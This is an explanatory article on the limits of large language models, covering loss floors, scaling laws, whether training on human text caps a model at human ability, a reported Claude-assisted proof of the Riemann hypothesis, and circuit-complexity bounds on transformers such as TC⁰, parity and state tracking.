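# Performance limits of large language models in principle and in practice

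## What is the difference between a limit in principle and a limit in practice?

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is a neural network that predicts text one small piece at a time. Claims about what these models cannot do refer to two kinds of limit. An in-principle bound is a limit that researchers prove from stated assumptions about the model's training objective, its architecture or computation itself, and no amount of effort can overcome it while those assumptions hold. A practical bound is the limit that models reach with the data, training methods, computing budget, prompts and tools actually available, and researchers find it by testing models. People use "cannot" for both, which is one reason they often misunderstand each other when they argue about language models.

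### How a language model works

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that assigns a probability to each possible next word, given the words before it. More precisely, the model predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An English word averages about 1.3 tokens, so a 100,000-word novel is roughly 130,000 tokens. One run of the network, called a forward pass, uses the text so far to assign a probability to each possible next token. A program picks one of these tokens, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again.

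Nearly all current models use a network design called the transformer, in which every forward pass goes through the same number of layers, however hard the next token is to predict. The context window is the maximum number of tokens that a model can process at once. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) gives 256,000 tokens as an example of its size in real models.

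The network's predictions depend on its weights, the often many billions of numbers that training adjusts. In pretraining, the network processes trillions of tokens of text, mostly from the web, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more likely to be predicted. Later stages train the model to follow instructions and give answers people prefer. In another method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make correct responses more likely.

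A trained model can write a chain of thought before it answers, which is intermediate text that it can use in later steps. It can also use tools by writing a command, such as a web search or a calculation, for another program to carry out. The result then goes into the context window as more text.

### Four things a limit can be about

Someone who doubts that a language model can write a good 100,000-word novel might have any of four obstacles in mind.

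One is the training objective. Suppose that data and computing power were unlimited, so that nothing held the model back except the task it learns from, which is predicting text. Some predictions would still miss, because people do not write predictably. If half of all writers would continue a sentence with "red" and half with "blue", the best possible model gives each word a probability of one half, and it is wrong half the time. The usual measure of error in training, the cross-entropy loss, splits exactly into two parts, as *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) sets out:

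loss = H(Y | X) + E[ KL(P ‖ Q) ]

X is the text so far, Y is the next token, P is the true probabilities and Q is the model's. The first term is the entropy, the uncertainty about the next token that remains even when P is known exactly. The second term measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones, averaged over texts, and it is zero only when they match. When "red" and "blue" are equally likely, the first term is 1 bit. A model that gave "red" 90% and "blue" 10% would have a loss of about 1.74 bits, which further training could reduce to 1 bit but no lower. *Know Your Limits* (Badger and Neligeorge, 2025) therefore treats the entropy of language as a limit on how accurate any language model can become.

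This is a floor under prediction error and does not limit the quality of writing. A model that had reached the floor would produce text with the same statistics as the text it learned from, including good novels. The question for the novel at this level is whether perfect prediction of human text, plus a suitable opening, would be enough to produce a good one. *Intrinsic Entropy of Context Length Scaling in LLMs* (2025) defines a separate floor for each length of visible text. More visible text can only lower the floor, since a line in the last chapter may be predictable to a reader who remembers the first chapter and a surprise to anyone else.

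The architecture also limits what a model can do, however it is trained. An architecture's expressivity is what it could compute with some setting of its weights, even if an engineer had to set them all by hand. For the novel, the question is whether any weights would let a transformer of a given size use a promise from page 3 when it reaches page 390, while spending the same number of layers on each token. More training data cannot shift this kind of limit, but a different design, extra layers or a chain of thought can.

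Weights that can do a task are of little use if training on the available data doesn't find them. Whether training finds them is called learnability, which theorists have studied much less than expressivity, as Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity*. The two can differ even on tiny problems. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) trained small transformers on parity, which means deciding whether a string of ones and zeros contains an odd number of ones. Several theories imply that transformers cannot express a general solution, and the networks did fail. But they failed to fit even their training examples, which suggests that the training procedure got stuck, whatever the architecture could express, and that the theories predicted the failure correctly but probably for the wrong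 reason.

Data also matters at this level. Gan, Ren and colleagues (2026) even say in *Beyond the Black Box* that the scale, diversity and quality of the data define the limit of a model's potential. For the novel, the questions are whether the training data holds enough whole books, and whether correcting a network one token at a time teaches it to keep chapter 30 consistent with chapter 2. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards needs something that a program can check, and it is not obvious what that would be for a novel.

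Spending more money improves a model, up to a point. In *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, the removable part of the loss shrinks as the number of weights N and the amount of training data D grow, through two terms of the form A·N^(−α) and B·D^(−β), where A, B, α and β are positive constants. Adding weights achieves almost nothing when the data term dominates, as does adding data when the network is too small. Jurafsky and Martin report a 2022 result by Hoffmann and colleagues that, to make the best use of a computing budget, both N and D should grow roughly as its square root, so a developer with four times the computing power would about double each.

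Finally, some limits come from how people use a finished model to write the novel. A single draft takes some 130,000 forward passes and would fit inside a context window of 256,000 tokens, with nearly as much room again for notes. One user could ask for the whole book in a single request, while another could build a writing system, a program that calls the model many times to plan, draft, remember and revise. The books may be very different even though the weights are the same. These limits are the easiest to move, because a better prompt, a better memory or a larger budget requires no retraining.

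A 2023 discussion shows how easily people shift from one level to another. *The Limit of Language Models*, a LessWrong post, is mainly about the training objective. It argues that predicting human text well enough would in the end require superhuman intelligence. It adds that the training data and the architecture will restrict what a model attains, so an upper bound existing in principle "does not mean it will be realised in practice". The author seems to have added the remark about architecture after a commenter objected to a version that mentioned only the data. The commenter argued that in practice a model's structure limits it at least as much as its training does, and that some architectures could not do certain things under any training method. The author agreed to add the point but replied that such limits belong to particular models and do not apply to every system that learns by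 predicting text.

The author and the commenter disagree less than they seem to, since the author was defending a claim about the objective and the commenter was making one about architectures. But nobody in the exchange offered a measurement to support the commenter's "at least as much", and whether architecture or training limits a model first may well differ from task to task.

### What "tighter" can mean

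A bound is tight when real performance comes close to it and loose when real performance stays far below it. This sense is more useful than taking "tighter" to mean "lower", which would leave nothing to investigate. For one system under fixed conditions, performance in practice can never exceed what is possible in principle, so the practical bound is always lower than or equal to the bound in principle.

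*Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (Markov, 2014) applied this idea to computer chips, where the gaps are easy to quantify. The laws of thermodynamics require at least 2.85 × 10⁻²¹ joules to erase one bit of information at room temperature. If each of a billion logic gates erased a bit three billion times a second, that minimum would add up to less than a hundredth of a watt, while the chips of the time used up to 100 watts. Forecasts of how long engineers could keep packing more transistors into chips also diverged. Two calculations from basic physics gave 150 and 600 years, while the industry estimated 10 to 20. The physical bounds were correct, as far as anyone knew, but they had almost no bearing on what a chip designer could do that decade.

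The size of the gap between the two limits affects how one should respond to a failure. Suppose an architecture had a proven limit of ten million words per story, but models built on it began to contradict themselves after twenty thousand. The proof would not explain the contradictions, and better data or a better writing system might fix them. If the contradictions began at nine million words instead, spending more on the same design would make little sense.

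### When the two bounds describe different systems

People sometimes appear to exceed a limit in principle. One of Markov's examples is the diffraction limit on how small a spot a lens can focus light into. For the 193-nanometre lasers that chipmakers use, the limit is about 69 nanometres. Chipmakers nevertheless used these lasers for several generations of chips, down to the 14-nanometre generation, whose features should have been too small. They did it partly by distorting the mask, the stencil that the light passes through, so that the blurred image came out in the right shape. The optics still held, but the supposed limit on manufacturing assumed a mask that looks like the intended image, and the chipmakers had stopped using such masks.

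Arguments about language models go wrong in much the same way when they extend a proof about one system to another. A proof that no transformer of a certain size can carry out some long calculation in a single forward pass applies only to that single pass, so a language model may still be able to do the calculation by other means. A model that writes a chain of thought runs the network again for every token, with its own earlier steps in view, and Kolaitis and Sengupta note that transformers with this ability are strictly more powerful than transformers without it. A model with a calculator hands the work to another program.

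The opposite mistake is just as easy to make. With enough intermediate tokens, a transformer can in theory simulate any computation, but this doesn't show that a commercial model with a budget of a few thousand tokens can. Altabaa and colleagues guarded against this mistake when they tested theories of the single forward pass on large commercial models. They switched off reasoning in the main comparison so that the theory and the test concerned the same thing.

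In theoretical models, a transformer can take inputs of any length, but real context windows have a maximum. A typical theoretical result is that no single network of fixed size solves a task at every length. Altabaa and colleagues observe that at any one length, a large enough model might succeed by memorising a table of answers. A table covering inputs as long as novels would be far too large to build, but a theorem about all lengths still does not establish what happens at 130,000 tokens unless it includes numerical bounds.

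Turing proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it will ever stop. But as Markov remarks, software developers do decide this for particular programs whenever they review each other's code. Similarly, a proof that no model can keep every possible story consistent would leave open whether a model can keep a particular story consistent.

### What proofs, successes and failures can establish

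A proof can rule out a task for every system that meets its assumptions, but the absence of such a proof does not show that the task is possible. Altabaa and colleagues stress that some theories supply only loose upper bounds, so when one of them classes a task as easy, this means only that the theory does not rule it out. Other theories give explicit weights that solve the task, which settles expressivity but not learnability, since training may never find those weights.

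A model can do a task if there is some prompt, budget and set of tools with which it succeeds. A single success therefore proves that the system can do the task, but not that it can do so reliably. A system that produces one good novel in a hundred attempts can write a good novel in this sense, but someone still has to read through the attempts to find it.

A failed attempt does not show that a task can't be learned. The parity study allowed for this by training the same network five times, from different random starting points, for each combination of task, input length and amount of training data. It counted a task as solved at a given length if even one run reached 90%, on a scale where chance scores zero, with whatever amount of training data worked best. A task labelled "hard" is therefore one that a four-layer network failed to learn from at most 65,536 training examples. A bigger network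 or a different training method might do better.

If many models fail with many prompts and generous budgets, it is reasonable to suspect a deeper obstacle, though this evidence is inductive and a new method can quickly overturn the conclusion. Identifying the obstacle takes a different kind of experiment, one that changes a single possible cause and holds the rest fixed. For example, when a heroine's eyes change colour in chapter 12, the cause could be a poor prompt, a summary that dropped the detail, training that did not teach the model to use text from so far back, or an architecture that makes this impossible.

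## Does learning from human text cap a model at human ability?

Many people assume that learning from human text caps a model at human ability. In pretraining, a language model gets its best possible score by matching the probabilities of human text exactly, which would make it write the way people do. The text contains only proofs that people have already found, so training never seems to push the model past the best of its human authors. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, a newsletter essay, calls this argument common and tries to refute it, and its author admits to having been confused about it for a long time. If the argument were sound, it would limit, in principle, any model trained only to predict text.

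### Predicting a text can be harder than writing it

The usual argument against a cap is that predicting a text can take more ability than writing it. Yudkowsky's *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), a post by a well-known writer on the dangers of AI, gives the example of a web page that lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its two factors. The person who made the list only had to choose primes and multiply them. A model reading from left to right sees each product first and has to factor it to predict what comes next, and no publicly known method does that quickly on an ordinary computer when the primes are large enough. Another example in the post uses a hash function, which scrambles a piece of text into a short code. Anyone can compute the code from the text, but a model that sees the code first would have to recover the text from it.

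Ordinary text has the same property. Researchers writing the results section of a paper report what happened in their experiment, but a model predicting those results from the methods section would have to know how the experiment would turn out. The web also has many games between chess engines such as Stockfish, which play far better than any person, and a model could only predict their moves reliably by playing chess at that level. Engines, instruments and events determined much of what people typed in such texts. Authors can also spend an hour on a verse that the model has to predict with a single forward pass per token.

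So the training objective keeps rewarding improvement after a model has reached human level. But the model would not necessarily show this extra ability in what it writes. Asked to continue a game between two beginners, a perfect predictor would play a beginner's blunders, because those are the most likely next moves. Yudkowsky compares it to an actress who knows you well enough to predict your mistakes and perform them on stage without being prone to them herself. To draw out the extra ability, a user would need, for example, a prompt that calls for it, a different way of picking tokens from the model's probabilities, or further training.

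The prediction objective does not prevent a model from writing a good novel. Given the opening chapters of a good novel, a perfect predictor would continue as well as the people who write such openings usually do, so like them it would sometimes lose track of the plot and sometimes finish a good book.

### What real models learn

Yudkowsky concluded that predicting text is a harder task than being a human, and called this a mathematical truth. Several critics agreed that the objective has no human ceiling but thought little followed from this about actual models. One of them proposed a version of rock paper scissors in which you see your opponent's move in advance, but in encrypted form. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, so in one sense the game is harder than proving Fermat's Last Theorem. A program trained on it will win a third of the time, the same as if it played at random,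 and the difficulty of perfect play is irrelevant to how good the program is. Language models are also far from perfect prediction.

Another critic pointed out that human brains also try to predict what the senses will detect next. Doing that perfectly would require understanding everything in the observable universe, which people do not. A learner with limited resources uses them where they reduce its errors most for the effort. A language model therefore learns grammar and common facts long before hash functions, which would take enormous effort to learn and improve its predictions of only a handful of tokens.

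The critic with the encrypted game also asked whether a model does its best thinking *in order to* predict what a person would say or *by* predicting what a person would say. To test this, one could ask a model to forecast the outcome of a news story directly, and then to predict the words of a person thinking the story through step by step. If the second forecast is better, some of the model's ability comes from copying human steps of thought. A model that works this way has less to copy as it approaches the ability of the best human thinkers.

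This suggests a weaker and more plausible version of the human ceiling, in which gains from imitation level off near human ability without hitting a hard limit. Training text directly demonstrates the next skill until a model reaches that level, but after that the model has to learn from indirect evidence, such as engine games and experimental results. On this view, the trend from OpenAI's GPT-2 to GPT-4 would not extend far beyond human ability. Progress would continue by other mechanisms, probably more slowly.

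That claim concerns a practical bound, so examples about primes and hashes do not refute it. It was never cleanly tested either, because developers added other kinds of training before reaching the limits of imitation. A later reviewer of Yudkowsky's post remarked that the question of what a model trained only on human text could do had become academic by 2024.

### What the loss floor measures

Researchers can at least estimate how far a model is from perfect prediction. They train many models of different sizes on different amounts of text, record the loss of each, and fit a formula known as a scaling law:

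loss = floor + A/N^a + B/D^b

The last two terms are the part of the loss that shrinks as the number of weights N and the number of training tokens D grow. If a were 0.3, for example, doubling N would cut A/N^a by about 19%. The floor is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and text.

Liu (2024), in *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test*, reports that Hoffmann and colleagues' fit put the floor at 1.69 nats (about 2.4 bits) per token, which is the uncertainty of a choice among 5.4 equally likely tokens. Liu uses a version of the law based on computing power to estimate that GPT-4's loss was about 0.14 nats above the floor. On these figures, the unpredictability of the text accounted for more than nine-tenths of GPT-4's loss.

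The floor on a model's loss depends on the text and has no fixed relation to the skill needed to reach it, so it would be a mistake to infer that GPT-4 had nine-tenths of all possible ability. A list of coin flips has a floor of one bit per flip, and a model can reach it by always giving heads and tails equal probability, which takes no ability. Liu also gives an opposite example, a run of digits from very deep inside the number π. The digits look random, and a model that treats them as random has a loss of 2.3 nats per digit. But a short program can generate them, so their true entropy is zero, and a model that recognised them and could compute them would have almost no loss.

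The π example also shows why a fitted floor may be too high. Anything that no model in the experiment can predict looks the same as noise, so a list of hash codes and their source texts would count as unpredictable even though a capable enough predictor could work it out. No general method can prove that a text's entropy is at least a given amount. Estimates for English also differ. Liu converts Hoffmann and colleagues' floor to about 0.54 bits per character, while Claude Shannon had people guess a text letter by letter in 1951 and arrived at a range of 0.6 to 1.3.

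The gap above the floor does say something about how long a model could pass for a person. Liu imagines a judge who knows exactly how probable each token would be from a human and from the model, and who reads until the odds are ten to one. On average, each token adds an amount of evidence equal to the gap, so the judge needs about this many tokens:

ln 10 / (loss − floor)

For GPT-4, that is about 16 tokens. Liu estimated that real judges take 5 to 14 times as long, based on a 2023 online game in which people chatted for two minutes and then guessed whether their partner was a bot. Halving the gap doubles the length of text a model can produce before the judge decides. Liu treated peer review of scientific papers as a test of this kind and calculated that enlarging a GPT until its papers passed would cost about 200 years of the world's economic output. Liu was therefore virtually certain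 that the first artificial general intelligence would not be a scaled-up GPT.

For a novel of 130,000 tokens and a judge ten times slower than the perfect one, the same formulas imply that the model would need more than 10¹⁸ times the computing power used to train GPT-4. This extrapolates a fitted curve extremely far beyond its data, and the test is harsher than any a reader would apply, because the judge can catch a model by punctuation habits that don't affect enjoyment of the book. Still, the calculation gives a sense of how loose the in-principle bound could be if developers only scaled up text prediction.

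### Why a good guesser can be a poor author

Models overtook people at predicting the next token years ago. *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022) describes two experiments that compared them on ordinary web text. The experiments measured how often the first guess was right, and perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, which depends on how much probability the guesser gave to the actual next token. People did worse on both measures than even small models such as GPT-2-large, whose longer texts tended to become incoherent.

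*The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) points out that a model can win this contest and still be poor at planning, and that its lead may partly come from knowing more general facts than any one person. The contest also requires little planning, because at every step the model continues a text that a human author has already organised. When a model writes a story, it has to organise the text itself.

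Average loss barely reflects this weakness because few tokens depend on distant text. Suppose that in a 130,000-token novel, 500 tokens depend on some detail from much earlier, such as who has the key or which brother died. A reader who remembers the detail can predict the token with near certainty. A model that fails to retain it assigns equal probability to four options, which adds ln 4, or about 1.39 nats, to its loss on each of these tokens. Averaged over the whole book, this adds only 0.005 nats per token, a small fraction of the 0.14 that separated GPT-4 from the floor. But if the same model wrote the book and picked among the four options at random, it would get about 375 of the 500 details wrong.

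These numbers are invented, but measurements on real text fit the pattern. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) used language models to look for long-range structure in English texts from a variety of sources. It found a small but significant amount of mutual information between widely separated characters, so knowing one slightly reduces the uncertainty about the other. Given more of the preceding text, the models also predicted a growing share of characters with near certainty. Distant text can therefore make some characters much easier to predict while hardly changing the average predictability. The study does not show how many of these connections have to do with plot.

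The guessing experiments prompted an argument about whether people were still better at whole passages. One commenter said they were, because a person's article plainly belongs among human articles, while a model of the time would produce something incoherent that no person would write. Another replied that people could not lose such a contest, because it defines the target as whatever people write. The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so a model that predicts each token better than people do should also predict the whole passage better.

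A model can have low loss and still write badly. Loss depends on how much probability the model gives to text that people wrote, while a reader judges the text that the model writes. If the model puts 1% of its probability on absurd continuations, its loss rises by only 0.01 nats per token, but about one in every hundred tokens it writes will be absurd. That is about 1,300 in a novel, even if none of them leads to further mistakes.

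A low loss is therefore weak evidence that a model can write a coherent book. A model could also become much better at keeping a long story consistent while its average loss barely changed, so a flattening loss curve is not good evidence that its long-form writing has stopped improving.

### Models that outplay their sources

Chess provides a clear test of whether a model can exceed the people it learned from, because ratings measure skill directly. In *Transcendence* (2024), Zhang and colleagues trained transformers to predict moves in recorded games by human players below a chosen rating. A model trained on players rated up to 1,000 reached a rating of about 1,500 when it nearly always played the move to which it assigned the highest probability.

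The explanation is that weak players make different mistakes. In a given position, most of them may find the sensible move while the rest make various blunders, so choosing the most probable move works like taking a majority vote. But a model trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not clearly surpass them, and a vote cannot produce a brilliant move that hardly any of the voters would consider. Voting would probably help a novelist less than a chess player, since the most expected turn in a story is seldom the best one.

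Reinforcement learning removes the dependence on human examples more thoroughly. In 2017, DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go entirely by playing against itself. It then won 100 games to none against the earlier program that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. With language models, reinforcement learning usually starts from a network already trained on human text, so some of its attempts succeed. When a program checks the answers, training can strengthen reasoning that no person has written down, as long as the model happens to produce it and the answer passes the check.

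### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge had found with Claude, Anthropic's model. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and was the most famous open problem in mathematics. It concerns the points where a certain function equals zero, which mathematicians use to describe how the prime numbers are distributed. Williams (2026) notes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested 2050 as a possible date for an AI-assisted proof.

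Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. Volunteers had confirmed that the formal statement is the Riemann hypothesis, that the code compiles, that it proves exactly that statement, and that several independently written checkers accept the proof. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes a separate check of all 175,187 files, which found no errors. Rubinstein also reports that on 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines.

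Claude and Levent Alpöge worked on the proof together. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a *Quanta Magazine* report that contrasts Alpöge's months of repeated, expert-guided work with a batch of results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. In a letter quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alpöge says he steered the work towards a promising combination of two ideas, after which Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". In August, Anthropic had reported that an earlier attempt by Claude did not resolve the hypothesis but produced a new related result.

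Claude's proof refutes the simple claim that systems built on language models can't exceed human ability because they learn from human text. Generations of mathematicians had looked for a proof, and nobody had written one down for Claude to copy. The result also counts against the expectation, at least in mathematics, that progress would slow near human level once imitation was no longer enough. According to Williams, a language model had first solved a fairly well-known open problem only six months earlier.

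The proof does not show what text prediction could achieve by itself, because Claude was also trained further after pretraining and had a proof checker and an expert collaborator. The result alone does not show how much each contributed. To find out, someone would have to give the same tools and collaborator to a model trained only to predict text. Liu's estimate that scaling up prediction alone would be ruinously expensive could still be right, because nobody reached this proof that way.

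People also disagree about how far the success extends beyond mathematics. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky's view that the methods should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". Williams thinks the ability may not carry over far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding, and that models that solve the hardest mathematical problems may still struggle to plan a wedding. Writing a novel is a difficult case on either view. A program might catch some contradictions between chapters, but none can verify that a chapter is worth reading the way Lean verifies a proof.

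## What can a transformer not compute?

A transformer takes a fixed number of consecutive steps to produce each token, however long the text before it, and most of the proven limits on transformers follow from this. In a forward pass, the network represents every visible token as a list of numbers and sends these lists through its layers. Each layer begins with attention, in which every position takes a weighted average of information from the positions up to its own, with more weight on those that match it better. A small network then processes each position separately. Each layer handles all the positions in parallel but needs the previous layer's output, so a network with 64 layers takes 64 consecutive steps whether the text is a paragraph or a novel.

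This design suits modern chips, which do many calculations at once, and makes transformers fast to train. Older recurrent neural networks read a text token by token and update a running state. They take more consecutive steps for a longer text but are harder to run in parallel. Theorists want to know which tasks need those extra steps.

### The class TC⁰

Complexity theorists describe parallel work of this kind with circuits, which are networks of simple gates that turn input bits into an answer. An AND gate gives 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate gives 1 if any of them is, a NOT gate reverses its input, and a majority gate gives 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. The depth of a circuit is the length of the longest chain of gates between input and answer, which is the number of steps that must happen in order. Each circuit handles only one input length, so solving a problem for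 inputs of any length requires a family of circuits, one for each length.

TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits of these gates can solve when their depth stays within one fixed limit for all input lengths and the number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length. Each gate except NOT may have any number of inputs. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) lists multiplication, division and sorting among the things these circuits can compute. Without the majority gates, the circuits define a smaller class called AC⁰.

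The central theorem is that a standard transformer without a chain of thought can solve only problems in TC⁰. The proof builds a small circuit for each part of a layer and joins these circuits. *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers* (2022) gives such circuits for the embedding of tokens, attention, the small network in each layer and the final choice of output. Since the number of layers is fixed, the combined circuit also has a fixed depth. Kolaitis and Sengupta explain in their August 2026 survey that the circuits use majority gates because attention has to average many numbers.

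The theorem allows the number of bits the network uses to store each number to grow with the logarithm of the text's length, which is enough to tell positions apart. A 130,000-token novel, for example, needs 17 bits to number its tokens. If the number of bits stays constant as the text gets longer, the transformer can solve only problems in AC⁰.

The kind of attention also matters. Real models use softmax attention, which gives every visible position some weight. Theorists often replace it with average-hard attention, which divides the weight equally among the best-matching positions and ignores the rest. According to the survey *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (2023), the first proof of the TC⁰ limit covered average-hard attention, and later proofs extended the limit to softmax attention. Chiang's *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) proves the limit for both.

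*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) points out that earlier proofs of the TC⁰ limit added up long lists of numbers exactly and rounded only the total, while real hardware rounds after every addition. The paper proves the limit again with rounding at each step, but only for fixed-point numbers, and leaves the floating-point numbers of real models as an open question. It also shows that the limit is close to exact, because transformers can solve every problem in TC⁰ if their width may grow with the length of the text.

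### Five cups

Suppose five cups, A to E, stand in a row, and someone keeps swapping two of them.

| Swap | Row afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | A B C D E |
| places 1 and 3 | C B A D E |
| places 3 and 5 | C B E D A |
| places 2 and 4 | C D E B A |

Cup A ends up in place 5. If the first two swaps had come in the opposite order, it would have ended up in place 3, so counting how often each swap occurs is not enough to locate it. Following the swaps one at a time is easy, because there are only 120 possible arrangements and each swap turns one into another.

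A transformer that has to answer in one pass receives the whole list of swaps at once. It could combine neighbouring swaps into pairs, then the pairs into fours, and so on. Each round halves the list, so 1,000 swaps take 10 rounds and a million take 20. The number of rounds therefore grows slowly with the length of the list, while the number of layers stays fixed.

The class NC¹ contains the problems that circuits can solve when their gates have at most two inputs and their depth grows with the logarithm of the input's length. It includes all of TC⁰. In the 1980s, David Barrington proved that following five shuffled cups is complete for NC¹, which means that very shallow circuits can translate any problem in NC¹ into a question about cups. If a single transformer could answer the cup question in one pass at every length, TC⁰ and NC¹ would therefore be the same class. Most complexity theorists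 believe they differ, but nobody has proved it.

Five is the smallest number of cups for which this holds. The traditional shell game, which *MET-Bench* (2025) uses to test AI models, has three. Rearrangements of three or four objects can be broken down into a few stages of clock arithmetic, in which the count returns to zero after two or three steps, and circuits with majority gates can do this counting. Mathematicians call such systems soluble. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) proves that, if TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, transformers with average-hard attention and logarithmic precision can follow all soluble systems in one pass, but no others.

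A transformer can track even five cups if the number of swaps is bounded. In *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, Brösamle and Eckstein (2026) prove that a transformer can follow any process with finitely many states up to a chosen length if its depth and width grow with the logarithm of that length. Combining 131,072 swaps in pairs, about one swap for each token of a novel, takes 17 rounds. If each round needed three layers, a 51-layer network could do it in a single pass. The theorem about cups therefore does not rule out a model that follows every swap in any ordinary novel, although training might never produce the necessary weights.

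With a chain of thought, the model can write down the new row after each swap. Each forward pass then needs only the latest row and the next swap to look up the result in a small table.

A different architecture can also avoid the limit. In *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) trained several kinds of network to track successive rearrangements of five objects. A recurrent network with one layer learned to do this at every length tested, while transformers and two state-space models, S4 and Mamba, needed more layers for longer sequences. State-space models update a running state, but are easier to run in parallel than recurrent networks. Merrill and colleagues proved that S4 and Mamba are also confined to TC⁰. Some newer designs, including a version of Gated DeltaNet, escape this limit while remaining fairly easy to run in parallel.

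### What is proved and what is conjecture

The result about cups is one of many that depend on an unproved conjecture. If certain complexity classes differ, a single pass also cannot evaluate nested logical formulas, decide whether a route connects two points in a network or solve systems of linear equations. Theorists have proved very few such differences. No one has even proved that TC⁰ differs from P, the class of problems that an ordinary program can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Hardly anyone expects the two to be equal, but without a proof that they differ, no problem in P is known to be outside TC⁰.

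The argument about cups relies on a riskier conjecture than the argument about linear equations. If TC⁰ equaled NC¹, the argument about cups would fail, but the one about linear equations would still hold because it needs only the weaker assumption that TC⁰ differs from P.

Chen, Peng and Wu proved a limit in 2024 that needs no conjecture. It concerns chains of lookups in which each answer determines where to look next, like a treasure hunt where every note gives the location of another. A transformer with L layers cannot follow a chain of L lookups of this kind when

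H · d · p ≤ n^(2^(−4L))

Here H is the number of attention heads in a layer, d is the size of each head, p is the number of bits per number and n is the length of the prompt. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (Kurtulush, 2026) solves the inequality for n to find when this limit applies to a real model. For a model with 28 layers and an H · d · p of 57,344, the prompt would have to be about 10^(10^34.4) tokens long, a number with more than 10³⁴ digits. The bound is certain, but it is too loose to matter for any text that will ever exist.

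### Parity

Some transformers can compute parity, the task of deciding whether a string contains an odd number of ones, although people often say that none can. Circuits in TC⁰ can compute it because they can count. Theorists have proved outright that circuits in AC⁰ can't, which is one of the few separations established this way. A transformer with a constant number of bits per number therefore cannot compute parity in one pass at every length, and this result doesn't depend on any conjecture.

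The claim that transformers cannot compute some functions usually goes back to Hahn's *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (2019). Hahn proved that transformers with hard attention, where each head reads only the best-matching position, cannot compute parity. The proof fixes a small share of the input bits so that they attract the first layer's attention, then does the same for each later layer. The output then depends on only a limited number of the remaining bits, however long the string is. Flipping any other unfixed bit changes the parity but not the output, so the transformer must be wrong on one of the two strings.

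Softmax attention can average over the whole string, and *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (Chiang and Cholak, 2022) uses this to build a transformer that computes parity exactly. If k of the n bits are ones, the average is k/n, and the rest of the network computes from this fraction whether k is even. *A completely uniform transformer for parity* (2025) improves on this with a three-layer network whose settings do not depend on the length of the string.

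These constructions are fragile. In Chiang and Cholak's network, a small change to the weight that computes k/n ruins the accuracy. As strings get longer, the probability the network assigns to the right answer also falls, to barely more than half. Many language models use a 16-bit number format called bfloat16, in which neighbouring numbers between a half and one are 1/256 apart. Once a string has more than 256 bits, k/n and (k + 1)/n can round to the same number, and the network then can't tell an odd count from an even one. Chiang and Cholak also found that a transformer did not learn their solution through training.

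### Keeping track of a story

Merrill and colleagues apply the cup game to fiction. In their example, Alice, Bob, Carl, Dan and Emma each have a coin, all of them dimes except Carl's, and then Alice and Carl trade coins. Keeping track of the odd coin through many such trades is the same problem as following a game with five cups. They conclude that transformers and the state-space models they studied cannot, in the worst case, track people and objects through a long narrative, again assuming that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ.

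The worst case depends on how the problem is written. Merrill and colleagues note that chess is hard to follow when the record gives only the squares a piece moves from and to, and that standard notation, which also names the piece, may be easier. They also note that an earlier, widely used test of tracking objects in text isn't complete for NC¹ because of how it phrases the moves.

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy* sorts such tasks into four levels, which it illustrates with programming. The easiest level has values that never change, and the next has values that a later statement can replace. Then come values that depend on their own previous value, such as x = x + 5, and finally values that come from another variable, as in a swap. In a novel, the four might look like this:

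- Emma was born in Leeds.
- Emma is now in Paris.
- Emma turned the sign on the door over again.
- Emma and Alice exchanged coats.

A model can tell where Emma is from the latest sentence that gives her location. It needs the whole history to tell which way the sign faces or who has the red coat, unless the text later restates these facts. Novelists usually do restate them, because readers forget too, so the hardest kind of tracking is probably rare in ordinary fiction, with exceptions such as a farce about switched suitcases. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy* found that some Python programs depend heavily on long histories and others hardly at all, but it leaves open how common this dependence is in natural text.

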